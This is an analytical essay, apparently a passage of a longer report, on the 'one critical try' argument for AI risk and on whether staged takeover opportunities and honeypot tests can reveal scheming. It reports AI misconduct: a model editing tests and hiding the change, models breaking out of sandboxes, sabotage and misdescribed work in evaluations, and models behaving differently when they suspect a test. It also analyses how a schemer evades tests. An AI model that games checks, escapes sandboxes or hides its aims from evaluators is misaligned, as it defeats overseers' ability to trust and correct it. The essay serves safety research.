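Collier writes that the book's claim that we have one shot rests on an unstated assumption, that current AIs differ so much from a superintelligence that "studying them can't teach us anything". In an earlier version of her review, which Harms quotes, she called present work "irrelevant" to whatever lies on the other side of FOOM, a nickname for an AI's explosive self-improvement. In her reply to him, she agreed that she had used the most extreme formulation available and that it wasn't accurate. She still maintains that the book's arguments for why current techniques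 will fail depend on our learning little about superintelligence from those techniques.

Harms denies that Yudkowsky holds the view she describes. He imagines Yudkowsky calling the work "insufficient", because people can spend a long time on a problem that is too hard for them without getting close to a solution. He also points out that the book discusses current systems throughout and calls interpretability researchers "heroes". To show that having one shot doesn't make preparation useless, he compares superintelligence to a killer asteroid that astronomers have noticed so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. People already have spacecraft and know a lot that would help. Even if the attempt is similar to things they have done before, they still get only one shot, because a collision would be global, lethal and irreversible.

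The asteroid comparison refutes Collier's claim that having only one shot implies having learned nothing, but it also shows that having only one shot doesn't make failure likely. An asteroid follows known laws of motion and doesn't behave differently when it has a real chance of hitting Earth, so engineers could calculate the push it needed and might be quite confident that it would work. The asteroid fits premises 1 and 2 but not premises 3 and 4, which are the main reasons for Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. Harms adds that superintelligence might be qualitatively different from earlier AIs. This worries him more, but he says that the danger doesn't depend on it. He may be right about the danger, but being nearly certain of disaster would require some such difference.

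In her reply, Collier said she would agree with a book whose title claimed only an "Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". She objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that no one's plans can work. This matters to her because people who think disaster is merely possible have to weigh risks and consider how future AIs might help, while people who think it is inevitable can only try to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Harms conceded that the book doesn't show that everyone would certainly die. He would be skeptical of a reader who reached Yudkowsky's level of confidence just from reading it.

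Some defenders of the strong conclusion rely on the book's qualification about current techniques, which Shlegeris also notes in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. Harms doesn't think this qualification justifies certainty. He argues that the outcome depends on how good alignment techniques will be when somebody first builds a superintelligence, which he doesn't consider easy to predict.

Harms later moved a little closer to the view of people who hope to learn as AI gradually improves. He had assumed that any imperfectly aligned AI with a real opportunity to disempower humanity would cause a catastrophe. He now thinks there may be an exception for an AI that is nearly "corrigible", meaning that it is nearly always willing to let people correct it. Such an AI probably wouldn't seize power every time it could, and its developers might remove the remaining faults through slow, careful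 work. If training reliably produced such AIs, imperfect alignment could still carry over. Harms sees little hope of that unless the leading companies are heavily restricted and show much more competence and paranoia than they do now.

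## How the book restates the 2022 "first critical try"

Yudkowsky had already made most of this argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. He introduced it as "a poorly organized list of individual rants" (quoted by a commenter on *Irretrievability*). MIRI later republished the essay with a new introduction. He was writing for people who already argued about alignment and knew some machine learning. The argument that became the gap between before and after is in items 3 and 10 to 15. Items 4 to 9 mostly explain why anybody would have to run a dangerous AI.

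### The items in plain words

Item 3 is about the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. If that AI is unaligned, it kills everyone, so nobody gets to try again. Yudkowsky adds that no authority will tell people in advance which things they have to get right. His examples of a dangerous level include an AI that can design molecular machinery and pay an unwitting person to mix the ingredients, and an AI that can break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on hacked computers. The second AI counts as dangerous even if it couldn't yet kill everyone by itself. The book draws the line at the power to kill everyone (p. 161), which is simpler but makes it less clear which side of the line such an AI falls on.

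In item 10, Yudkowsky explains why ordinary training doesn't solve this problem. Developers usually fix a fault by correcting the model when it goes wrong. They can't do that if the fault kills the people who would correct it, so they have to train the AI while it is too weak to do much harm. Its good behaviour then has to continue through what he calls "a big distributional shift to dangerous conditions".

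Item 11 adds the problem of cost. Some failures are too expensive to repeat even if they hurt nobody, and developers couldn't run a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology to learn from each. An AI that succeeded at such a task would have learned its skills on cheaper tasks and applied them far outside its training, where its alignment would also have to hold.

In item 12, Yudkowsky says that becoming more intelligent is a drastic shift because it gives an AI new options in the world and probably even more new ways of thinking. A fault might not show up at a safe level of intelligence, or might come back after developers had suppressed it.

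In item 13, Yudkowsky considers how many faults stay hidden in this way. His example is an AI that behaves better than it otherwise would to deceive its developers. Knowing nothing else, he guesses that this problem appears midway through the sequence of alignment problems, so about half of them would first appear later. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, produce them, and find solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared. In his later example of two dozen changes, developers also see early signs of only half.

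The fraction is only as reliable as the guess about deception. Mild forms of deception have appeared early. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview, Soares says Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited the tests that its program was supposed to pass. When a user objected, it apologised, edited the tests again and hid the change better. If this is a weak form of the same problem, deception comes early in the order and more than half of the problems may still be to come. But it may be a different, easier problem that tells us little about the order.

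In item 14, Yudkowsky writes that an AI first considers killing and replacing its programmers as a real option when it fully expects to win. Developers could train a weaker AI against an imitation of that situation, but he expects the result to be a set of local patches that would break in a superintelligence. He adds that the developers would also be in unfamiliar conditions, because all their experience would come from systems that were not fully dangerous, and their working methods might fail.

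Item 15 adds that AI may improve quickly, and that many of the things that kept it aligned may then break at about the same time. Yudkowsky compares this to human evolution, which "trained" people to pass on their genes. He estimates that farming arrived about 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and it didn't immediately break the link between what people wanted and what spread their genes. Then a great deal of technology, including contraception, arrived in one late burst. This is a single case, and evolution is very different from gradient descent. Yudkowsky expects that objection and replies that human evolution is the only known case in which such a process has produced general intelligence.

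### Where each item went

The table compares these items with the book's account of the gap and with the page on before and after in the online supplement.

| 2022 essay | The book on the gap | The supplement's page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3: one critical try | Kept, as "one shot at the real test" | Kept, and a note still has the old phrase |
| 4–7: a deadline and a pivotal act | Replaced, in later chapters, by a worldwide halt | Replaced by advice to back off |
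| 10: alignment learned in safety must hold in danger | Kept, as two periods | Kept, as alignment that must "carry over" |
| 11: failures cost too much to repeat | Dropped | Dropped |
| 12: new options and new ways of thinking | New power only | Both, and smarter successors as well |
| 13: many problems stay hidden at safe levels | Dropped | Only a parallel from physics |
| 14: a real chance to win comes only when it is dangerous | Implied by the definition | Explained through Bob and through a weaker AI that developers fool |
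| 15: fast progress breaks many safeguards at once | Speed only, in the comparison with reactors | Dropped |

A note about Newton's mechanics provides the parallel from physics. The theory passed a vast number of tests, but it would fail if used to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings beforehand were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. This resembles item 13, since the theory's fault hardly shows at ordinary speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares end the note by remarking that it is hard to get theories to work "on the first critical try", so they did not drop the phrase entirely.

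The printed chapter therefore keeps the claim that methods must carry over but leaves out most of the 2022 reasons they might not. It doesn't explain how a smarter AI's thinking might change, how many problems might stay hidden, why several safeguards might fail together, or why cost would keep training far from the real task. *Resources for Chapter 10*, the supplement's front page for the chapter, lists what the authors thought they had covered in print: what makes an engineering problem hard, what people can learn from past ones, and how to behave when facing one.

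That choice made the argument much easier to follow. Readers can see why engineers can't repair a probe on its way to Mars without knowing any machine learning, and the two periods make the difficulty easy to remember and repeat. But a probe illustrates items 3 and 10 far better than items 12 to 14, because it doesn't notice that it is out of reach and change its behavior. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith also cites the moon landing as something complex that people got right the first time, after working in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to learn from. He separates the claim that people must get the first critical try right from the claim that they can't learn enough beforehand. The book's examples establish the first claim for a general reader, but the second depends on reasons specific to AI, few of which appear in Chapter 10.

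### Unlimited retries

In the introduction to the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky says none of the difficulties he lists is impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. In item 3 he says that if people could go back four years every time an AI destroyed all the galaxies, they would find out within a century which bright ideas worked. So he did call alignment solvable with unlimited retries, but he also allowed a century. In item 4 he says a deadline would threaten humanity even with unlimited safe retries, and so would having only one critical try, even with unlimited time.

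A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes a similar distinction with asteroids. If people can send up one mission after another until the asteroid arrives, they face a deadline. Relying on a shield close to Earth is a critical try, because only the impact can test the shield, however early they finish building it.

Yudkowsky values retries because people tend to find the simple, robust method late. His example is the function that neural networks apply to each unit's output. For decades most researchers used a sigmoid, a smooth curve that squeezes any number into a narrow range. The standard sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so ten layers of sigmoids can weaken the training signal by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. The function that replaced it, ReLU, is just max(x, 0), with a slope of 1 for every positive input. Yudkowsky expects people to go into the first critical try with the equivalent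 of sigmoids. He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky kept the remark when he began speaking to wider audiences. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him in 2023 saying that he expects people could solve the problem with "unlimited time and unlimited retries", and he used the phrase "first critical try" moments later. The passage on page 161 of the book and the supplement's page on before and after keep only the second point, that people get one shot. The authors still don't say that aligned superintelligence is impossible, but the old remark made this clear by specifying that people lacked time and retries.

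### The pivotal act

In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that somebody would have to take the critical try soon. Item 4 of the essay says that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. Yudkowsky compares a weak, harmless AI to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later. He concluded that the first developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one.

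His usual example was to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He argues in item 7 that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything like this, so the AI that people needed to align would have to be dangerous. He would have settled for one that carried out such an act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The supplement's standard of no catastrophe is much stricter.

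The book replaces the pivotal act with a worldwide halt. In item 4 Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by all the powerful actors would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. Soares now asks for something close to that. On Clearer Thinking he calls for a global ban on superintelligence research and for governments to monitor AI chips and data centres. He accepts that a ban can't last forever and would use the time to make people more intelligent, in the hope that they could then solve alignment.

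The book therefore uses the gap as a reason for everyone to refuse the test, whereas in 2022 the gap was a test that some developer had to pass within a couple of years. General readers can act on this more easily than on a plan to melt the world's computer chips. But the argument no longer includes a definite measure of how capable an aligned AI would have to be. Yudkowsky used to ask of any alignment proposal how it would help with a system that could shut down every GPU on Earth. Chapter 10 does not raise that question for readers who hope moderately capable AIs and good defences will be enough.

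### How Soares puts it aloud

Soares's interviews from the autumn and winter of 2025 are closer to the 2022 essay than the printed chapter is. On Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg asks whether the companies could join in a single careful project like the Manhattan Project. Soares replies that this would work if people had some "go back in time and try again cards". He says that first theories are always a little wrong and that with AI "you don't get retries". Here he restores the remark from item 3 in self-explanatory wording.

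Greenberg also passes on a listener's complaint that climate scientists have data and models while people worried about AI have only hand-waving. Soares answers with a version of the Bob example, in which people who trust the candidate and people who don't both predict a good week in a small village. This makes the argument sound untestable. Soares seems aware of this, and says that he would have had to answer this way a few years ago, but that there is now evidence from AIs with drives nobody asked for.

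In KERA's *When will A.I. want to kill us?* (2025), a broadcast interview with Krys Boyd, he comes nearest to item 14 when he says that an AI that understands its surroundings may treat a fake escape route differently from the first real one it sees. He then imagines many AIs that run the economy and at some point realise that they no longer have to listen to people. He compares them to a general who realises that he could stage a coup, perhaps some time after he first had the power to do it. The printed definition has nothing like this comparison, which illustrates the problem better than a space probe does because the general's behaviour changes when he sees his chance.

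Soares also tells Boyd how other sciences got through their early mistakes. Alchemists poisoned themselves with mercury, people who studied radiation died of cancer, and the first builders of rocket engines blew themselves up. The next generation read the journals and invented safety valves. He says that with superintelligence, there would be no next generation to learn from the mistakes.

### Heard as a claim about sudden takeoff

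In an online discussion of the book, Yudkowsky complained that some audiences seem unable to grasp the point. In his restatement, people can observe their failures and learn from them before the gap, but after it failure kills the observer. He added that alignment still has to carry over even if the transition is smooth. But he knew no way to say this that made people see the shift in conditions. They heard a claim about a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful in a very short time, or about one AI dominating the world. He called the idea an antimeme, meaning one that people somehow fail to pick up.

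The book's wording partly explains why readers expect the change from "before" to "after" to be sudden. People generally use those words for the two sides of an event, such as an earthquake, and the definition on page 161 describes two states with nothing in between. The story in the preceding chapters strengthens the impression, since Sable turns against its makers during a single run of 16 hours on 200,000 chips. Readers of the 2022 essay had more reason to expect suddenness, because item 15 says that fast gains in capability seem likely. Yudkowsky and Soares have since stopped relying on speed for this argument. Soares told Clearer Thinking that his view doesn't require one moment when superintelligence arrives, and that AI improving itself is "not central at all". The argument therefore depends less on suddenness than it did in 2022, even though its new name suggests it more strongly.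 The example of the general also fits a gradual change, because he may gain his power over many years and still realise it in an afternoon.

The older phrase led to a different misunderstanding. Some critics heard "first critical try" as "first try" and answered that there would be many attempts to align AI before any that could be fatal. One wrote that "last try" would be a better name for the system that ended human control. Others, including Paul Christiano, thought Yudkowsky was at least sometimes denying that people could learn from earlier experiments. The division into before and after avoids the first mistake because it doesn't depend on counting attempts, and the earlier experiments clearly belong to the period before.

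Participants in the discussion of *Irretrievability* still disagree about whose fault the second mistake was. Some say the critics attacked a position Yudkowsky never held. Item 3 supports them, because in it he wrote that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. Others reply that he often sounded as if very little of that information would help. Yudkowsky writes that his opponents are driven to "hurried misinterpretation" because the real point would devastate their position. One participant accepts much of the distinction but strongly rejects this account of the critics' motives.

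Another participant says they can't use phrases like "you only get one try" with most AI safety people outside MIRI, while members of Congress, their staff and national security professionals often understand immediately. The participant blames misinterpretations that the AI safety people have already absorbed. A simpler explanation is that these people have moved on to asking how much they can learn from the earlier tries, a question the phrase doesn't answer.

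## Whether the dangerous situation can be simulated in advance

Developers can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over, but they might be able to fake one. They could tell a model that it controls a weapon or has escaped onto the internet, let it act on computers cut off from the outside world, and watch what it does. If it tried to seize power, they would learn that its aims were bad while they could still retrain it. If it declined, they would have seen how it behaves when it thinks it can win. A term as mock dictator of a town wouldn't provide that evidence about Bob.

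Researchers already simulate dangerous situations on a small scale with "honeypots", tests that offer a model an apparently unguarded chance to misbehave, such as a way to cheat on a programming task. A staged chance to take over would be a honeypot with much higher stakes. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider using one for training. Developers would make a weaker AI believe that it was about to gain a decisive advantage, then train it not to use the advantage. They object that such an AI would differ from a dangerous one both in which deceptions it could detect and in which options it had.

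### Fooled AIs and fake weapons

According to the supplement, an AI that falls for the trick is "dumb enough to be fooled", and a superintelligence would not be. Developers would therefore have tested their method only on AIs unlike the superintelligence it needs to work on.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the last AI that a staged takeover opportunity can fool and the first AI that could really take over. Taking over means getting past all of humanity's defences, which is presumably much harder than spotting developers' fakes. If models stayed easy to fool until just before they could take over, the last one fooled would be a lot like the first dangerous one, and its behaviour would be good evidence of what the dangerous one would do. But if they learn to spot fakes years earlier, there will be a long period in which no staged takeover convinces them and no real one is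 possible. The models of 2026 often suspect that they are being tested, though they seem to be far from able to defeat humanity, which favours Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

Their other objection is that an AI in a staged test sees "fake weapons instead of real weapons". Being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. A model whose instructions say it can shut down a power grid has only that sentence as evidence. An AI that found the flaw in the grid's software itself would have probed the system and seen its commands take effect, and these observations would all be consistent. To imitate that, developers would have to build a fake grid that responded correctly to every check the AI thought to make, and a more capable AI would think of more checks. To fake a chance to take over the world, they would also need a fake world that reacted convincingly.

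Small opportunities are much easier to stage than large ones. Developers can leave a real password somewhere the model isn't supposed to look, and almost nothing about the situation has to be faked. But the result only shows what the model does with a password, so people still have to guess what it would do if it controlled an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of how an AI thinks could help developers design a simulation that put it in nearly the same state of mind as a real opportunity would. But only a real opportunity could test that theory.

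### What a thousand clean tests prove

Staged opportunities would still be useful if a long run of good results made scheming very unlikely. Suppose developers think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or scheming. An aligned AI passes every test. A scheming AI passes each test with probability s, and the results are independent, so it passes n tests in a row with probability sⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI is aligned after n clean tests is

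0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × sⁿ) = 1 / (1 + sⁿ).

| Probability s that a scheming AI passes one test | Probability of alignment after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 99.996% | 458 |
| 0.999 | 73.1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 52.5% | about 46,000 |
| 1 | 50% | no number is enough |

A schemer that slipped up in one test in a hundred would almost certainly give itself away within a thousand tests. One that slipped up in one test in ten thousand would pass all thousand about 90% of the time, so the developers would learn little from a pass. If a schemer were certain to pass, they would learn nothing from a pass about whether the AI was scheming.

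Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, raises s. Let r be the probability that a scheming AI suspects a given test strongly enough to behave well, and let d be the probability that it misbehaves when it doesn't. The AI fails a test only if it doesn't suspect the test and also misbehaves, so s = 1 − (1 − r)d. Suppose d is one in ten. If the AI never suspects a test, s is 0.9, and 44 clean tests are enough to reach 99%. If it suspects nine tests in ten, s is 0.99. If it suspects 999 in a thousand, s is 0.9999. A cautious schemer would behave well even when it seriously suspected a test but wasn't sure, because it could wait for a better opportunity.

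The formula also overstates the probability of alignment if the results aren't independent. Suppose half of all scheming AIs recognise every test, while the other half fail one test in a hundred. On average, a scheming AI then passes 99.5% of tests, and with that figure the formula gives a 99.3% probability of alignment after a thousand clean results. The correct probability is about 67%, because the tests catch nearly all the schemers that sometimes fail but none of those that recognise every test. Another million tests of the same kind wouldn't help. Developers would do better to run a hundred very different tests than a thousand similar ones.

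Retraining causes a related problem. When a model fails a test, developers usually train it further and test it again. The training may have improved its aims, or it may have taught the model to recognise that sort of test. The model would pass either way, so developers can't tell from the result which happened.

An AI that will form dangerous aims only after the test has an s of 1, as a sincere Bob does, however realistic the test is. A more realistic test can expose only an AI that already has such aims.

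### How often models suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has published a clean result of this sort for models from late 2025. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage. The two Claude models often refused some of the work, which isn't sabotage but leaves the testers without evidence of how the models would have done it.

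Similar tests of later models have found some bad behaviour. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and was much more likely to misrepresent its own reasoning in its outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. So the tests can still distinguish between models, and s was well below 1 for at least some kinds of misbehaviour. But AISI lists evaluation awareness and the limited number of scenarios as weaknesses of its results.

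Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that it was probably fictional. The finding comes from Neo Research, a laboratory. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as another model that can detect evaluations. The spread across companies suggests that evaluation awareness comes with general ability rather than from one developer's training methods.

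In December 2026 AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers how this and several related trends affect "monitorability", the extent to which monitors, often other AI models, can catch a system that misbehaves. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

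AISI tested several models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, that model considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote, in its reasoning before answering, that evaluators were reading that reasoning. OpenAI found in its own tests that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

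The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility that it was in a test, not how often it concluded that it was. Its importance also depends on how often the same thought occurs when Mythos 5.2 is doing real work. Suppose half of all its runs are tests. If the thought occurs in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, a run in which it occurs is a test only 52% of the time, so the thought barely helps the model tell tests from real work. If it occurs in only 5% of real tasks, a run in which it occurs is a test 95% of the time, and the model can detect tests well. The 96% figure comes only from tests, so it can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

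Anthropic has its own measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which goes beyond what the model writes. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look inside the model during simulated conversations and tasks, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

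This is closer to the r in the formula than AISI's figure is, since it counts only cases in which the suspicion mattered. But it doesn't show what the model chose to do. A model that suspected a test might have behaved better, or behaved worse because it thought nothing was at stake, or just mentioned its suspicion and carried on. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the effect. The post says developers should want "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic asks for this in its document on how Claude should behave. Claude may say that it suspects a test, but should act as if the consequences may be real. If a model did this consistently, the tests would be just as informative even if it recognised all of them.

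### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 behaved much better than Mythos 5, released earlier that year. The company put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other files and systems, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

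Better training or a greater tendency to suspect tests could explain this improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.2 always held back when it suspected a test and otherwise broke out as often as Mythos 5. It would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios for the rate to fall from 39% to 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% comes from a different test, but it shows that suspicion could be common enough to account for the whole improvement.

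Anthropic's own measurements make that explanation less likely. If suspicion restrained the model in only 43% of scenarios, the rate would fall from 39% to about 22%, and something else would have to explain the rest. Suspicion also influenced Opus 5.5's choices less often than Mythos 5.2's, yet Opus 5.5 stayed inside the sandbox almost as often. If suspicion were the main reason the models stayed inside, Opus 5.5 should have broken out more. The comparison is rough, since the scores and the sandbox results come from different scenarios and the interpretability tools may miss some suspicions. Still, it suggests that training made a real difference.

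According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI had a similar disagreement in October 2026, before Mythos 5.2 came out, over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Both had found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 would behave differently if only its beliefs about the test changed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. The experiment used a honeypot in which the model could take an illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line identifying the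 environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

Fable 5.1 therefore had the same information but hardly acted on it. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 may be the first model whose rate of cheating depends on whether someone tells it about the test. In the earlier formula, a model that cheats like Fable 5.2 has a 66% chance of passing this test when it isn't told about it and a 93% chance when it is. Starting from even odds, a tester would need 12 clean runs without telling the model, or 64 after telling it, to be 99% sure that it wasn't such a cheat. For a cheat like Fable 5.1, the tester would need 6 runs without telling it, or 7 after telling it.

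This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but some of the other findings suggest the same thing. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and in almost every environment it hardly cheated at all. But it did cheat when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws in the scoring, and it misdescribed some of its solutions in the honeypots. Its lying, overclaiming and exploitation of weak scoring seemed about as bad as Opus 5.5's. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have thought the model much more honest than it was.

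Both the experiment and the sandbox figures concern small-scale misbehaviour, and neither gives much reason to think that Mythos 5.2 is scheming. A model can behave better when it notices a test without having any larger plan, as most drivers do when they slow down near a police car. Training may simply have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in the model as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. But a clean result from Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret than the same result from a model that didn't notice tests or didn't care about them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges part of this problem by listing as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

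Developers can reduce the difficulty by repeating peralice's comparison on many more tasks and publishing how much the model's behavior differs. If a model behaves equally well whether or not it has reason to suspect a test, its good behavior in tests deserves more weight. But this evidence would still cover only opportunities that developers can stage convincingly, and they can't convincingly stage a chance to take over.

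### Keeping an AI in doubt

An AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation could also be useful. If it could never rule this out, it might turn down even a real chance to take over, for fear that its developers were watching and would delete it. This wouldn't require a perfect simulation, as long as the AI was unsure enough whether the real world was real. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider making an AI think it is in a simulation "a very hopeful idea".

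Suppose a scheming AI thinks there is a probability q that its opportunity is fake. If it acts and the opportunity is real, it gains G. If it acts and the opportunity is fake, its developers catch it and it loses L, which includes any later chance it might have had. It expects to gain from acting if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, so for it to hold back, as the proposal requires, q must be more than G / (G + L). If G and L are equal, the AI has to think a fake is more likely than not. If G is 99 times as large as L, it has to be more than 99% sure. L might well be large for an AI that can wait for later opportunities, but it is small for one that expects its developers to replace it next month.

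The idea might work for a while, especially with AIs that are unsure of their surroundings and in no hurry. But it would deter an AI without aligning it. The AI would still want to take over, so the deterrent would have to work at every real opportunity. It would also be weakest when people most needed it, because an AI that had built its own escape route and checked each step would have much better evidence of what was real than one that had only read about an escape route in its instructions. Keeping q high would get harder as the AI became more capable.

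The calculation also assumes that an AI will behave better when it thinks it is in a simulation, but Mythos 5 often behaved worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated versions of one of AISI's own evaluations, run after a security incident during the original test in July 2026. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies, although the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

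An AI that believes nothing is real can therefore lose a reason for restraint. Even with no plan to take over, it might do serious damage because it mistook the world for a test, and people would make that mistake more likely by deliberately keeping it unsure whether it was being tested. This also complicates the Bayes example, which assumed that an aligned AI always passes, because a model that behaves badly in a test might have behaved well if it had thought the stakes were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 used that explanation when it had no good reason to believe it.

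## Whether theory can replace the missing test

If nobody can test an AI in the conditions that matter, developers need some other reason to expect it to behave well there. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people in other fields occasionally "get it right on the first try" without a realistic test. They credit this to robust tools and strong predictive theories, which they think the field of AI clearly lacks. The gap would be much less frightening if somebody understood AI minds as well as physicists understand a spacecraft.

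### Two spacecraft sent to Mars

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Controllers had just commanded it to pressurise its fuel tanks. They had switched off the transmitter first because they feared the shock of firing the valves would damage it, so they received no data about the failure. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) examined about 60 possible explanations and couldn't prove any of them. It thought the most likely was that oxidiser had seeped through two check valves during the voyage, condensed in the cold tubing beyond them and then met the fuel, which ignites on contact with it.

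This explanation relied only on known physics. The board calculated that burning about 20 milligrams of oxidiser could heat a centimetre of the titanium tubing by 500°C, and the metal loses nearly all its strength above that temperature. After the loss, engineers tested valves identical to those on board and estimated that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through in eleven months even if both valves worked normally. The chain of events remained uncertain, because when Air Force researchers mixed the liquids in similar pipes, most trials produced no surge of pressure.

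*Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, explains how the valves came to be in that position. NASA originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 managers heard that early pressurisation had caused trouble on other spacecraft, so they decided to wait until Mars. That decision probably helped to destroy the spacecraft, because valves intended to work for five days near Earth now had to work for eleven months in much colder conditions.

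Yudkowsky uses this case in *Irretrievability* to argue that knowing the relevant laws of physics and testing parts in a vacuum chamber didn't make the mission a repeat of something familiar. He is right, but the later valve tests suggest that a modest experiment on the ground could have revealed the leak. The engineers knew enough theory to work out whether a leak would occur, but apparently didn't know they needed to check.

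NASA's Curiosity rover landed safely on Mars in August 2012, although engineers could not test the complete landing beforehand. Earth's air and gravity made that impossible, as Way explains in *Preliminary Assessment of the Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation*. *For NASA's Huge Mars Rover, Stakes High for Landing Success* reports that engineers tested the hardware in pieces and expected to run the whole system for the first time at Mars. They relied on simulation for the rest, running more than two million landings with randomly varied conditions, according to Cohen (2013) in a NASA magazine. The rover came down 2.4 kilometres from its target, closer than about three-quarters of the simulated landings that Way used for comparison.

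Ground tests had already saved the mission once. The team planned to use a heat-shield material that had worked on every Mars landing since Viking, but in June 2007 it dissolved in a test that imitated Curiosity's harsher descent, so they replaced it. Cohen also describes how the team invited veterans of other programmes to look for flaws in the landing plan, came back a year later with answers, and repeated this until the sceptics were satisfied.

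The flight still produced surprises, though generous safety margins covered most of them. High in the atmosphere the spacecraft slowed down faster than in any of the simulated landings, but the guidance system corrected for this. A smaller error was potentially more dangerous. Gravity at the landing site was slightly weaker than the onboard software assumed, so the rover touched down about 0.1 metres per second slower than the intended 0.75. It was luck that the error went in this direction. Way points out that an equal error in the other direction could have brought the rover to its limit of 0.85 metres per second or beyond. A more detailed gravity model already existed, but the engineers hadn't fully appreciated how much the difference mattered.

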